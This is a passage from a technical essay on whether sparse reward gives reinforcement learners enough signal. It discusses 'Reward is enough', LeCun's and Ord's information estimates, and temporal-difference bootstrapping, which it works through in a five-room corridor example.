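# Is reward too sparse to learn from efficiently? Value functions, bootstrapping and planning as sources of extra signal

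## What the question is and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting. The agent observes its environment, chooses an action, and receives a number, the reward, that grades how things are going. Nobody tells it what it should have done instead. Richard Sutton, interviewed for *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* in Communications of the ACM, called this feedback evaluative rather than instructive. In the opening chapter of *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, Sutton and Barto (2018) name trial-and-error search and rewards that often arrive well after the actions that earned them as the two features that set the field apart.

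The delay can last a whole game. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, learned from a reward of 0 on every move but the last, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The reward-is-enough hypothesis in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) is that intelligence and its associated abilities can be explained as what an agent needs to collect as much reward as possible, even when the reward is this simple. For example, a squirrel whose only goal is to minimise hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead animals that would steal them.

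Towards the end of the paper, the four authors discuss questions that people often ask them, including "Is the reward signal too impoverished?" The worry is that, even if maximising reward would produce all these abilities, there may be no agent that can learn to do it in a complex, unknown environment without far too much experience.

They answer in one paragraph that an effective agent can draw on signals besides the reward. It can learn a value function, which predicts how much reward is still to come, and these predictions provide "rich secondary signals" for further learning. The agent updates earlier predictions using later ones, which they call "recursive bootstrapping". An agent can also learn to predict what it will observe, and use those predictions to plan. Finally, it can watch other agents, as a baby watches its mother, with no prepared set of demonstrations. They are tentative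 about this last source, and in a later interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton described imitation as a small addition to trial and error and prediction.

This reply is weak because the question is whether efficient agents "necessarily exist", and the reply only lists things that agents may use. Elsewhere in the paper, Silver and colleagues more or less concede that such agents do not necessarily exist. They offer no theoretical guarantee of sample efficiency, they expect the rate of learning to depend on the environment, the algorithm and the assumptions built into the learner, and they grant that one can construct artificial environments in which learning fails. They conjecture instead that, in practice, powerful agents in complex environments will become broadly intelligent. They call efficiency a challenge, and say that researchers who simplify the problem may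 only be side-stepping it. McGill University lecture slides on the paper, also titled *Reward is Enough*, similarly conclude that whether anyone can maximise reward efficiently is "our challenge as RL researchers".

### A corridor of five rooms

A small example can illustrate most of the terms. Five rooms, numbered 1 to 5, stand in a row, with an exit at the far end of room 5. The agent starts in room 1 and moves left or right on each step. If it goes left from room 1, it hits a wall and stays in place. Leaving through the exit earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, while every other step earns 0.

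The *state* is the information about the environment that the agent uses to choose an action, here the room number. Sutton and Barto's chapter on finite Markov decision processes requires a state to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. The room number is enough here, but if the exit were locked and the key were in room 2, the state would also have to record whether the agent had the key. Silver and colleagues avoid this requirement by letting the agent choose based on its whole history of observations and actions, which suits environments that the agent can only partly observe. The *actions* are left and right. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing between them, such as "always go right" or "toss a coin in every room".

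The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards usually discounted:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. Discounting makes it better to reach a reward sooner. Sutton and Barto set an exercise about a robot that earns +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and that shows no improvement however long it trains. In the corridor, if $\gamma = 1$, an agent that wanders for a thousand steps before leaving collects a return of 1, the same as an agent that walks straight out, so the objective doesn't favour leaving sooner. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the direct route from room 1 has a return of $0.9^4$, about 0.66, and every detour lowers it.

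A *value function* gives the return to expect from each state under a given policy:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything that might happen. A close relative gives the expected return for each pair of state and action. For the corridor one can work out the values exactly, with $\gamma = 0.9$:

| Policy | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 | Room 5 |
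|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Coin toss | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

The rewards in rooms 1 to 4 are all zero, but the values increase from left to right under both policies. An agent that knew either row of values could tell immediately that moving from room 2 to room 3 was a good step. Under "always right", each value is 0.9 times the value of the next room, so an agent with a good estimate for room 4 can estimate room 3's value before the run ends. Bootstrapping uses this relation, and the signal it produces at each step is called the temporal-difference error.

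The agent has to estimate the values in the table from experience. Sutton and Barto write that rewards are primary and values are secondary, and that without rewards there could be no values.

An *environment model* is a learned prediction of what follows an action, for instance that going right from room 3 leads to room 4. *Planning* means using such predictions to compare actions without taking them. Unlike a value function, an environment model can be learned from experience without reward. A walk from room 1 to room 4 and back earns nothing but still shows the agent how most of the corridor fits together.

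A *sparse reward* is zero on almost every step. The corridor's reward is sparse, and so is AlphaZero's. *Reward is enough* says that learning from long or infinite streams of experience is impossible "without intermediate feedback", which seems to conflict with AlphaZero's ability to learn from a sparse reward. The two are probably compatible because AlphaZero plays a great many games and gets feedback at the end of each. An agent with one very long life and one reward at the end of it would get no feedback until then.

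Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding an agent for progress toward its goal. A chess program should be rewarded only for winning, because if it were also rewarded for taking pieces, it might learn to take pieces and lose the game. Hints about how to win belong in the initial policy or the initial value function, where later experience can override them. Designers therefore often choose sparse rewards deliberately, accepting slower learning so that the reward reflects only the actual goal.

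*Sample efficiency* is how little experience an agent needs to reach a given performance. In the corridor, we can measure it by the number of steps the agent takes before it reliably walks straight out. Computation is measured separately, because an agent that stops after each step to replan with its environment model may need few steps but a lot of arithmetic.

### What "too sparse" runs together

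People who call a reward too sparse may have any of several difficulties in mind, and these come apart quite easily.

The plainest reason to call reward sparse is that it carries little information. A win or a loss gives at most one bit, however long the game. Rewards can be frequent and still have this problem. Suppose an agent in a corridor received −1 on every step until it got out, which is a common way to reward maze-running. This would encourage speed, but the agent would receive the same −1 whether it stepped left or right, so it couldn't learn which direction was better from any single reward.

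Credit assignment is the problem of determining which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later reward. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to Marvin Minsky's 1961 observation that a vast number of internal decisions lie behind each ultimate success. A coin-tossing agent that gets out of the corridor after thirty steps has gone left about a dozen times. None of those steps helped, but the single reward of 1 at the end does not distinguish them from the others. Pignatelli and colleagues give the example of a small environment in which the agent chooses between two actions in every state, but only the first choice determines whether it reaches the rewarded square, so every later action on a successful run precedes the reward without contributing to it.

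Sparse rewards usually make credit assignment harder. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) reports it as common wisdom that dense rewards are easier to learn from than sparse ones, all else being equal, chiefly because the feedback is immediate. That condition matters because the frequency of rewards and their delay can vary independently. A slot machine that pays out once in a thousand pulls gives a very sparse reward but poses no problem of delayed credit, since the payout follows the pull that produced it. An agent that receives a reward on every step for whatever it did a hundred steps earlier still faces a hard credit assignment problem.

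The agent first has to find a reward. Researchers call this search exploration, and it conflicts with using what the agent already knows. Sutton and Barto describe this dilemma as intensively studied for decades and still unresolved. The difficulty of the search depends much more on the layout of the environment than on the reward. A coin-tossing agent takes 30 steps on average to leave the five-room corridor, and would take 2,550 to leave one with fifty rooms. If any step to the left instead sent the agent back to room 1, the reward would be just as sparse, but the search would take longer. The average for five rooms would rise only to 62, but it would roughly double with each added room and exceed two quadrillion for fifty.

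The five-room example leaves out the difficulty of generalisation. An agent can keep a separate value estimate for each of five states, but not for every chess position. For chess it has to use a function with fewer adjustable parameters than there are states, and rely on what it learns about one position carrying over sensibly to others it has never met. Sutton and Barto say that this can work well but that much depends on the function. Sutton was more pessimistic in the interview with Patel. He said that the field has no methods that are good at generalising from one state to another, and that systems that generalise well do so because researchers tinkered until they did. Patel objected that language models now solve whole classes of Olympiad mathematics problems, and Sutton answered that nobody knows what those models had already been trained on. Sutton's claim is an expert's judgement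 rather than a measurement, but if it is even partly right, a richer reward would not remove the difficulty.

Some researchers sympathetic to reinforcement learning also treat these as separate abilities, each worth testing. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019), whose co-authors include Singh, Sutton and Silver, presents a collection of small experiments to probe the core capabilities of agents.

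The distinctions matter for judging the answer in *Reward is enough*, because the mechanisms it proposes don't all help with the same problem. Bootstrapped values mainly assign credit. Until the agent first leaves room 5, there is no reward to pass back, and every value estimate based on experience is zero. An environment model improves from the first step, even without reward, but a perfect map of rooms 1 to 4 doesn't show that the exit leads to reward. Watching another agent leave might help with that, if there is another agent and the learner can tell that it did well.

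### Reward as the objective, reward as the lesson

"Reward is enough" can mean two things. The first is that reward is the agent's only objective, so whatever it learns, from whatever data, it learns because that helps it get more reward. The second is that the agent learns only from reward, so everything it knows has to come from the reward signal. Silver and colleagues defend the first claim. Their answer on impoverished signals would make no sense under the second, because it involves predicting observations, which means learning from something other than reward.

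Soon after publication, in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), the psychologist Stephen Hanson asked Sutton whether the paper should have explained how agents build models of the world. Sutton replied that it couldn't, because it was about the problem and not about methods of solving it: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." In his view, reward specifies the problem well enough to drive the creation of a model, and the agent needs the model to get the reward. He and Barto had already warned in their textbook that failing to distinguish problems from solution methods causes many of the field's confusions.

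Besides its hypothesis, the paper conjectures that agents which learn by trial and error will reach general intelligence in practice. This is a claim about solutions, though it leaves the algorithm open. Sample efficiency matters to the conjecture but has little bearing on the hypothesis, which would survive even if every known algorithm were far too slow to be practical, because the paper expressly allows a good agent to use undiscovered algorithms.

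Several published replies criticise the objective and have little to do with sparsity. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) objects that a single number cannot adequately represent conflicting aims and proposes a vector of rewards, which could be just as sparse. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denies that reward maximisation explains knowledge, perception, language and the other abilities on the list. Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), found the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless". *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines an older claim of Sutton's, the reward hypothesis, that any goal can be expressed as the maximisation of cumulative reward, and distinguishes it from the claim about intelligence.

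The complaint that reward provides too little signal to learn from is an objection to reward as the only source of learning. Patel raised it with the example of a founder who spends ten years on a start-up and gets one payout at the end. Sutton answered with bootstrapping, in which each sign of progress raises the founder's prediction of success, and that rise rewards the step that led to it. Patel then asked whether this has enough bandwidth to take in everything a person picks up in a new job about the clients, the company and how things get done. Sutton replied, "We don't just learn from the reward. We learn from all the data." He said that the agent's model of the world comes from all its sensations, and that reward is a small but crucial part of that model. He did not dispute that the reward signal by itself is small, and its size can be calculated.

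## How much information a reward carries

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Facebook for years, has argued since 2016 that reward can supply only a small part of what an intelligent machine learns. He first made the argument with a cake analogy at that year's NIPS, a large machine learning conference. According to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019), he said that unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, is the bulk of the cake. Supervised learning, from examples that come with the right answer, is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry.

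LeCun (2017), in *A Path to AI*, estimated how many bits of information each layer provides. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. He credited pure reinforcement learning with "a few bits for some samples", supervised learning with 10 to 10,000 bits per sample, and the prediction of future video frames with millions. He also quoted Geoffrey Hinton's argument that a brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses and lives for about $10^9$ seconds, so it needs about $10^5$ constraints per second, which only the senses can supply. The argument is loose because it assumes that experience has to set each synapse separately. LeCun concluded that neither predicting human labels nor predicting a value function is enough. Four years later, Silver and colleagues offered value functions as part of their answer.

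LeCun's view of reward has changed little. LeCun (2019) renamed the bulk of the cake self-supervised learning, in which the machine predicts one part of its input from another, and kept reinforcement learning as the cherry. In *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, LeCun (2025) complained that reinforcement learning "requires insane amounts of trials". According to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), he told an audience in Davos in January 2026 that a car learning to drive from scratch by reinforcement would have to go off a cliff thousands of times before it learned not to.

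LeCun's cake analogy criticizes only "pure" reinforcement learning, in which the machine predicts nothing but reward. In the same 2017 slides he wrote "Not a jab at RL" and recommended Dyna, Sutton's 1991 design for an agent that tries actions in an internal model of its environment before taking them. The agent that LeCun sketched there has a critic as well as an environment model. Silver and colleagues also want agents to predict their observations, so the two sides differ mostly about how much agents should learn from reward and how much from other predictions.

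### Bits per token

LeCun's figures are rough magnitudes on a slide. The philosopher Toby Ord made a more careful estimate for language models in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge amount of text. They then often train it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where the model writes a long chain of reasoning and receives a pass or fail at the end.

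Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from seeing which token comes next. The amount falls to about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is, and to only a few once it has read trillions of tokens and can see the preceding text. Ord uses a figure of 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

For reinforcement learning, Ord assumes rollouts of more than 10,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens per competition mathematics problem in its first version and about 23,000 in a later one. A single pass or fail then gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that rollouts use a million tokens, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. He concludes that reinforcement learning cuts the information available per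 unit of computation by a factor of between a thousand and a million. If anything, this understates the gap, because a model has to write its rollouts one token at a time, which is slower than processing existing text. The gap also widens as tasks get longer, since a rollout of twice the length still ends in one pass or fail.

Ord checks his figure of 3 bits per token against the size of GPT-4, which he takes to have about $10^{12}$ parameters and $10^{13}$ tokens of training text. At roughly 30 bits of storage per parameter, the model has room for 3 bits per token. He is a little surprised at how well this fits, and 30 bits is probably too high. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, cites experiments in which networks stored only about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate GPT-4 could have stored about 0.2 bits per token,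 and the advantage of pretraining over Ord's two kinds of rollout would be about 2,000 and 200,000 instead of 30,000 and 3 million. Both gaps are still large enough to support his argument.

### A label against a pass mark

Patel had asked Sutton whether reward has enough bandwidth, and for a single question one can calculate the answer exactly. Suppose a model gives probability $p$ to the right answer. If a teacher shows it the answer, it learns $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is more the less it expected that answer. In reinforcement learning the model has to offer an answer of its own and finds out only whether it passed, so $p$ is also its pass rate. A pass teaches it $-\log_2 p$ bits and happens with probability $p$. A fail teaches it $-\log_2(1-p)$ bits and happens the rest of the time. The average is

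$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is called the entropy of $p$, and no learner can get more than this, on average, from one pass or fail.

| Pass rate | Bits from the label | Average bits from pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.081 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.011 |

At a pass rate of one half, a pass/fail reward and a label each provide 1 bit of information. At a pass rate of one in a thousand, a label provides nearly 900 times as much as the reward does on average. A fail then provides only 0.0014 bits, because the model was almost certain to fail anyway. Most of the reward's information comes from the rare passes, and a model that makes 1,000 attempts still has a 37% chance of never seeing one. An untrained language model guessing a single token from a vocabulary of 100,000 would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of hitting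 the right one, while a label would supply it immediately.

The comparison goes wrong above one half. At $p = 0.9$ the label seems to teach 0.15 bits and the pass mark 0.47, which is impossible, since anyone who sees the right answer can also tell whether their own was right. The mistake is to set one particular outcome for the label against an average over outcomes for the pass mark. If $p$ now stands for the probability that the model gives to the answer it offers, the label's average is

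$$H(\text{label}) = H(p) + (1-p)\,H(\text{other answers})$$

where the last term is the model's remaining uncertainty after a fail, when it knows that its own answer was wrong but not which of the others was right. With only two possible answers this term is zero, because failing with one reveals the other, and the two methods teach the same amount. With more answers the label always teaches at least as much. So the table is a fair guide to hard problems with many possible answers, and it is misleading for easy ones.

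How much this matters in practice depends on how long a learner stays at low pass rates. If every tenfold improvement took the same amount of computation, a model that started at one in 100,000 would spend about three-fifths of its training getting to one in 100. That assumption is a guess, though, and a pretrained model starts at a much higher pass rate.

The formula helps explain why self-play works. An agent playing a copy of itself wins about half its games, leaving draws aside, so each result carries close to one bit. Against a champion who beat it 999 times in 1,000, it would need about 88 games to get as much information. The copy also improves along with the agent, so nobody has to adjust the difficulty.

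For tasks without an opponent, a designer can arrange a curriculum, ordering the tasks so that the agent always has a reasonable chance of success. In the fifty-room corridor, a coin-tossing agent needs 2,550 steps on average from room 1, but if the designer starts it in room 50, it leaves on its first step half the time. Once it has learned to go right there, the designer can move the start back to room 49, and so on. This works only if the designer can choose where the agent starts, which isn't possible for a task like building a start-up.

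The formula is symmetrical, so an attempt also yields little information when success is almost certain. Ord points out that many practical uses need reliability above 99%, and at a 99% pass rate an attempt yields only 0.08 bits.

### One bit per episode

Schulman and his colleagues used this kind of count to make a prediction about LoRA (low-rank adaptation), an efficient way to train a large model further. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added weights, called an adapter. If reinforcement learning supplies very few bits, even a tiny adapter should have room for everything the model learns.

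They argue that supervised learning supplies a number of bits proportional to the number of tokens, while the usual reinforcement learning methods for language models supply a roughly constant number per episode, another word for a rollout. These methods, known as policy gradients, change the model's weights after each rollout by

$$G = S \times \mathrm{Adv}$$

Here $S$ is the direction that would make the rollout more probable, and $\mathrm{Adv}$ is the advantage, a single number. In the experiments, the advantage is the rollout's reward minus the average reward of all attempts at the same problem. The trainer can compute $S$ from the model and the rollout alone, so any information in the update about the grading must come from $\mathrm{Adv}$. This follows from the data processing inequality, a result in information theory that no calculation on a message can add information about its source.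 If the advantage can take $B$ distinguishable values, the update carries at most $\log_2 B$ bits about the grading, regardless of the rollout's length or the model's size.

A policy that never earns reward gets the same advantage for every attempt, so it learns nothing. The method also has trouble with the low pass rates in the table. With 32 attempts sampled per problem, a problem with a pass rate of one in a thousand will have no successful attempts about 97% of the time. Every advantage is then zero, and the problem contributes nothing to that update.

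The total information from rewards is small. At one bit per attempt, training on about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each gives at most 320,000 bits. By comparison, the smallest possible adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, the model Thinking Machines used, has about 3 million weights. Thinking Machines also count 5.3 million episodes in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which at the same rate would give 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte.

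As predicted, the smallest adapters reached the same accuracy as training all the weights on two sets of mathematics problems, whereas in supervised learning small adapters fell behind once the data exceeded their capacity. This fits the argument but is a weak test of it, because the smallest adapter had nearly ten times as many weights as there were bits to store. It would probably have matched full training even if the estimate of the number of bits had been several times too low. The useful change to the model may also be simple, in which case a small adapter would suffice however many bits the reward carries.

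*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes a more direct test on a toy problem, in which a small network had to memorise one number out of $N$. When shown the number, the network learned it in 2 episodes whatever the value of $N$. With only right or wrong as feedback, it took 19 episodes for 10 numbers, 129 for 100 and 599 for 500. This is unsurprising, since blind guessing would take about as long. The paper counts each right-or-wrong answer as a full bit, but by the entropy formula a guess among 500 equally likely numbers yields only about 0.02 bits. Somebody who could ask "higher or lower?" would get about one bit per answer and find the number in about nine questions.

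In a third version of the experiment, the reward grew as the guess got closer. This ought to supply more information per episode than a right-or-wrong reward, but the network learned more slowly. It took 7,004 episodes to learn one number out of 10, and with 100 or more numbers it had not succeeded after 10,000. The author thinks the network got stuck on guesses that earned partial credit. Poor settings might also explain the failure, and only 3 of 120 runs succeeded in a companion experiment with language models, so this result is weak evidence.

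### What the count leaves out

All of these figures are upper limits, as Ord says, and a learner may extract much less from either kind of training. A designer can raise the limit for reinforcement learning by giving partial credit. A score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, although Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of them.

More importantly, the count covers only the reward and leaves out what the agent learns about the corridor by walking through it. The proof in *LoRA Without Regret* limits what an update can reveal about the grading, not what an agent can learn about its surroundings. Thinking Machines accept this and say that the limit may apply only to policy gradients, since an agent that learned a model of its environment could get much more information from each episode. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) builds its framework on this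 wider view, in which data efficiency depends on what information the agent seeks, how it seeks it and what it retains.

Leaving out the observations makes little difference when a language model solves a mathematics problem on its own, because the model writes every token of the rollout and only the grade comes from outside. It matters more when the model runs a program and reads the error message, because a plain policy gradient does not train the model to predict that message.

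Value functions can't contain any information about reward that the rewards did not supply. Their extra signal has to come from observing which states follow which. In the corridor, the first exit shows that room 5 has value. The agent can learn that room 4 has value too only after it observes a step from room 4 to room 5, even though the reward for that step is zero. The "rich secondary signals" of *Reward is enough* therefore come partly from observed transitions, which a count of reward bits leaves out.

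Counting bits this way also assumes that every bit is equally useful. Ord's counterexample is the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, which a model has to predict in pretraining. LeCun doesn't really believe the assumption either. In 2017 he warned that his millions of bits from video were "unreliable bits". *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) argues that a machine should predict an abstract representation of video rather than individual pixels, because most of the detail is unpredictable and the representation can leave it out. Such a machine would discard many of the bits that made the cake so much larger than the cherry in LeCun's analogy.

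Language models often improve sharply after a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, and sometimes after ten, which is odd if the signal is as poor as Ord's figures suggest. Developers can also train a model to reproduce its own successful rollouts token by token. This gets far more bits out of the same text, so it should work much better if bits per token determined how well a model learns, but it reportedly works less well.

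A plausible explanation is that the two methods differ in what share of their information is relevant to the task. Token-by-token training pushes the model to reproduce every word of a successful answer, including words that had nothing to do with its success. The updates from those words act as noise and can obscure the part of the signal that bears on the task. A pass or fail carries very little information, but all of it concerns whether the model did the task. On this view, reinforcement learning has a high signal-to-noise ratio, and the number of bits in pretraining is a poor guide to how fast a model will improve at one particular thing.

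This explanation has a limit, because a few well-aimed bits can teach a model only things close to what it can already do. They cannot teach it a language from scratch. Thinking Machines gives about 1 bit per token as a typical figure, and at that rate a pretraining text of $10^{13}$ tokens contains $10^{13}$ bits. Collecting that many at one bit per rollout would take nearly two million times as many rollouts as DeepSeek-R1-Zero had. Most of those bits are surely trivia, but if only one in a thousand mattered, collecting the useful ones would still take nearly 2,000 such training runs. Even that estimate assumes a pass rate near one half, whereas an untrained model would produce a given ten-token sentence about once in $10^{50}$ attempts. So the signal-to-noise argument explains why reinforcement learning works so well as a finishing stage, but most of the learning still comes from prediction,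 roughly as LeCun said.

Ord suspects that reinforcement learning succeeds despite his figures because the shortage of information limits the range of things a model learns, not how good it gets at each one. DeepMind's agents for Atari video games and for Go soon became much better than people at the games they trained on, but training on one Atari game usually made an agent worse at learning another. Pretraining covers every topic that people have written about, so gains in one area tend to come with unplanned gains in others. Ord expects fewer of these unplanned gains as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. The game examples don't settle his hypothesis, because those agents trained on narrow tasks as well as receiving little information.

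The signal-to-noise argument also overstates the value of reward in one respect. A pass or fail is relevant to the task, but it doesn't identify which steps helped. A policy gradient multiplies the whole of $S$ by one number, so every token in a successful rollout is reinforced equally. In the corridor, a coin-tossing agent's wasted steps to the left would be reinforced along with the rest. These errors average out over enough rollouts, since steps to the right are more common in quick escapes, but the averaging requires more experience. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun describes reinforcement learning as a way to avoid some of this waste, in which the agent passes credit for the final result back to individual moves by correcting a value function that had rated them too high or too low.

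## How bootstrapping turns a final reward into step-by-step signals

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is the standard way to pass credit back to individual moves. Sutton (1988) gave the first formal results about it in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, but Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program already adjusted its evaluation of each position using its evaluation of the next one.

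Sutton's introductory example is a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. Suppose the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. The conventional method waits until Saturday and then corrects all the week's forecasts against the actual weather. A TD method raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is available, because Tuesday's forecast draws on one more day of evidence. Using a later prediction in place of the outcome is called bootstrapping. It works for predicting anything that unfolds over time, and reinforcement learning uses it to predict the return.

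### One prediction corrects another

The return from one moment is the next reward plus the discounted return from the moment after, or $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$. Averaging both sides gives the Bellman equation:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma v_\pi(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s\,]$$

The value of a state is the average of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. In the corridor example, the coin-tossing agent in room 3 earns nothing on the next step and is equally likely to move to room 2 or room 4. With $\gamma = 0.9$, those rooms have values of 0.21 and 0.45, which average 0.33. Multiplying by $\gamma$ gives 0.30, the value of room 3.

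Only the true values satisfy the equation. An agent has estimates, written $V$, and the TD error measures how far they miss on one actual step:

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

The first two terms are a fresh estimate of the return, which the agent makes one step later with one real reward in hand. The last term is the old estimate. If $\delta_t$ is positive, the step went better than the agent predicted. TD(0), the simplest TD method, then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the fresh one:

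$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

The step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one. At 1, the new estimate replaces the old one, while a small step size averages over many visits, which helps when what happens next is partly random. A Monte Carlo update has the same form but uses the actual return $G_t$ as its target, so the agent can't make it until the run is over.

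*Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, gives two reasons why the TD target is an estimate. The target uses the one next state that occurred instead of an average over all the possible ones, and it uses the agent's own $V$ because the true value is unknown.

They illustrate the errors with a drive home from work. The driver leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip. It is raining when she reaches her car, so she raises the estimate to 40 minutes. The highway is clear and she cuts it to 35, then a slow truck brings it back to 40. She turns into her own street expecting a total of 43 minutes, and 43 is what it takes. The changes in her prediction are +10, −5, +5, +3 and 0. They add up to 13, exactly the error in her first guess. If the estimates stay fixed during the run, the same holds in general:

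$$G_t - V(S_t) = \delta_t + \gamma\delta_{t+1} + \gamma^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

TD errors therefore split the one large error that a Monte Carlo learner gets at the end, and assign each piece to the step where the prediction changed. They also arrive sooner. A driver who is stuck in a jam 25 minutes after leaving the office, and now expects the whole trip to take 50 minutes, can correct her estimate of the trip time from the office while she is still in the jam.

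### The corridor, run by run

The driver gets a little information on every leg of the trip, whereas the agent in the corridor gets no reward until it leaves room 5. Suppose the agent walks straight from room 1 to the exit on every run. All the estimates start at 0, and the step size is 0.5. There is no discounting, so the correct value of every room is 1.

On the first run, the steps out of rooms 1 to 4 give no reward and lead to rooms with an estimate of 0, so their TD errors are 0. The step through the exit has a TD error of 1, which raises room 5's estimate to 0.5. On the second run, the step from room 4 to room 5 still gives no reward, but room 5 now has an estimate of 0.5. The TD error is therefore 0.5, which raises room 4's estimate to 0.25.

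| Estimates after | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 | Room 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Run 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Run 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Run 4 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 0.6875 | 0.9375 |
| Run 5 | 0.03125 | 0.1875 | 0.5 | 0.8125 | 0.96875 |

The estimate for room 1 first changes on the fifth run, and only to 0.03125. A Monte Carlo update would put all five rooms at 0.5 after the first run, because the return from each of them was 1. TD(0) needs nine runs to bring room 1 to 0.5. With fifty rooms, it would first change room 1 on run 50 and reach 0.5 on run 99. A larger step size makes the changes bigger but doesn't make them start sooner. Bootstrapping is the slower method on this straight walk, where chance plays no part, but it can learn from less experience when chance affects the outcome.

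What the agent gets in exchange is easier to see in the TD errors themselves:

| TD error on leaving | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 | Room 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Run 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Run 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Run 4 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Run 5 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

On the first run, the only signal comes at the exit. By the fifth run, every step produces a signal, and the signal from the step out of room 3, which earns no reward, is six times as large as the signal from the step that earns the reward. This is a small example of the "rich secondary signals" in *Reward is enough*.

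Each row still adds up to 1, so the agent has spread the same reward over more steps without finding any extra. If the runs continue, the errors shrink towards 0, because a TD error measures surprise and the agent learns to predict the reward fully. The slope in the estimates is permanent with $\gamma = 0.9$, but without discounting it disappears too, because every room ends up at 1 and the values no longer favour one direction.

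### Carrying the reward back faster

Sutton noticed this slowness in 1988 and suggested working through a finished run backwards. In the corridor, the agent would first update room 5's estimate towards the reward, then room 4's towards the new estimate for room 5, and so on. Room 1's estimate would reach 0.03125 after one run instead of five. However, the agent would have to store the run and wait for it to end, so it could not learn during the run. Sutton therefore recommended the backward order for learning from data already collected.

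Another solution is to wait a few steps before bootstrapping. The *n-step return* adds up $n$ actual rewards and uses the estimate only for what comes after them:

$$G_{t:t+n} = \gamma^n V(S_{t+n}) + \sum_{k=1}^{n} \gamma^{k-1} R_{t+k}$$

With $n = 1$, this is the TD(0) target. If $n$ reaches past the end of the run, the formula contains no estimate and is the Monte Carlo target. With $n = 3$, the first run through the corridor raises the value estimates for rooms 3, 4 and 5 to 0.5 and leaves those for rooms 1 and 2 at 0.

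TD(λ), which Sutton introduced in the 1988 paper, uses each TD error to correct the value estimates of the state the agent has just left and all the states before it, by an amount that shrinks with every step back. A state from $k$ steps earlier gets a share of $(\gamma\lambda)^k$, or $\lambda^k$ without discounting, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The agent can keep a running total of these shares, so it doesn't need to store the run. At $\lambda = 0$, only the estimate for the state just left changes, which is TD(0). Sutton proved that at $\lambda = 1$, for predictions that are linear in their parameters, the changes over a whole run add up to the same total as if the agent had waited for the outcome.

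The methods leave quite different estimates after a single run:

| Method, after run 1 | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 | Room 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD(0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Three-step return | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
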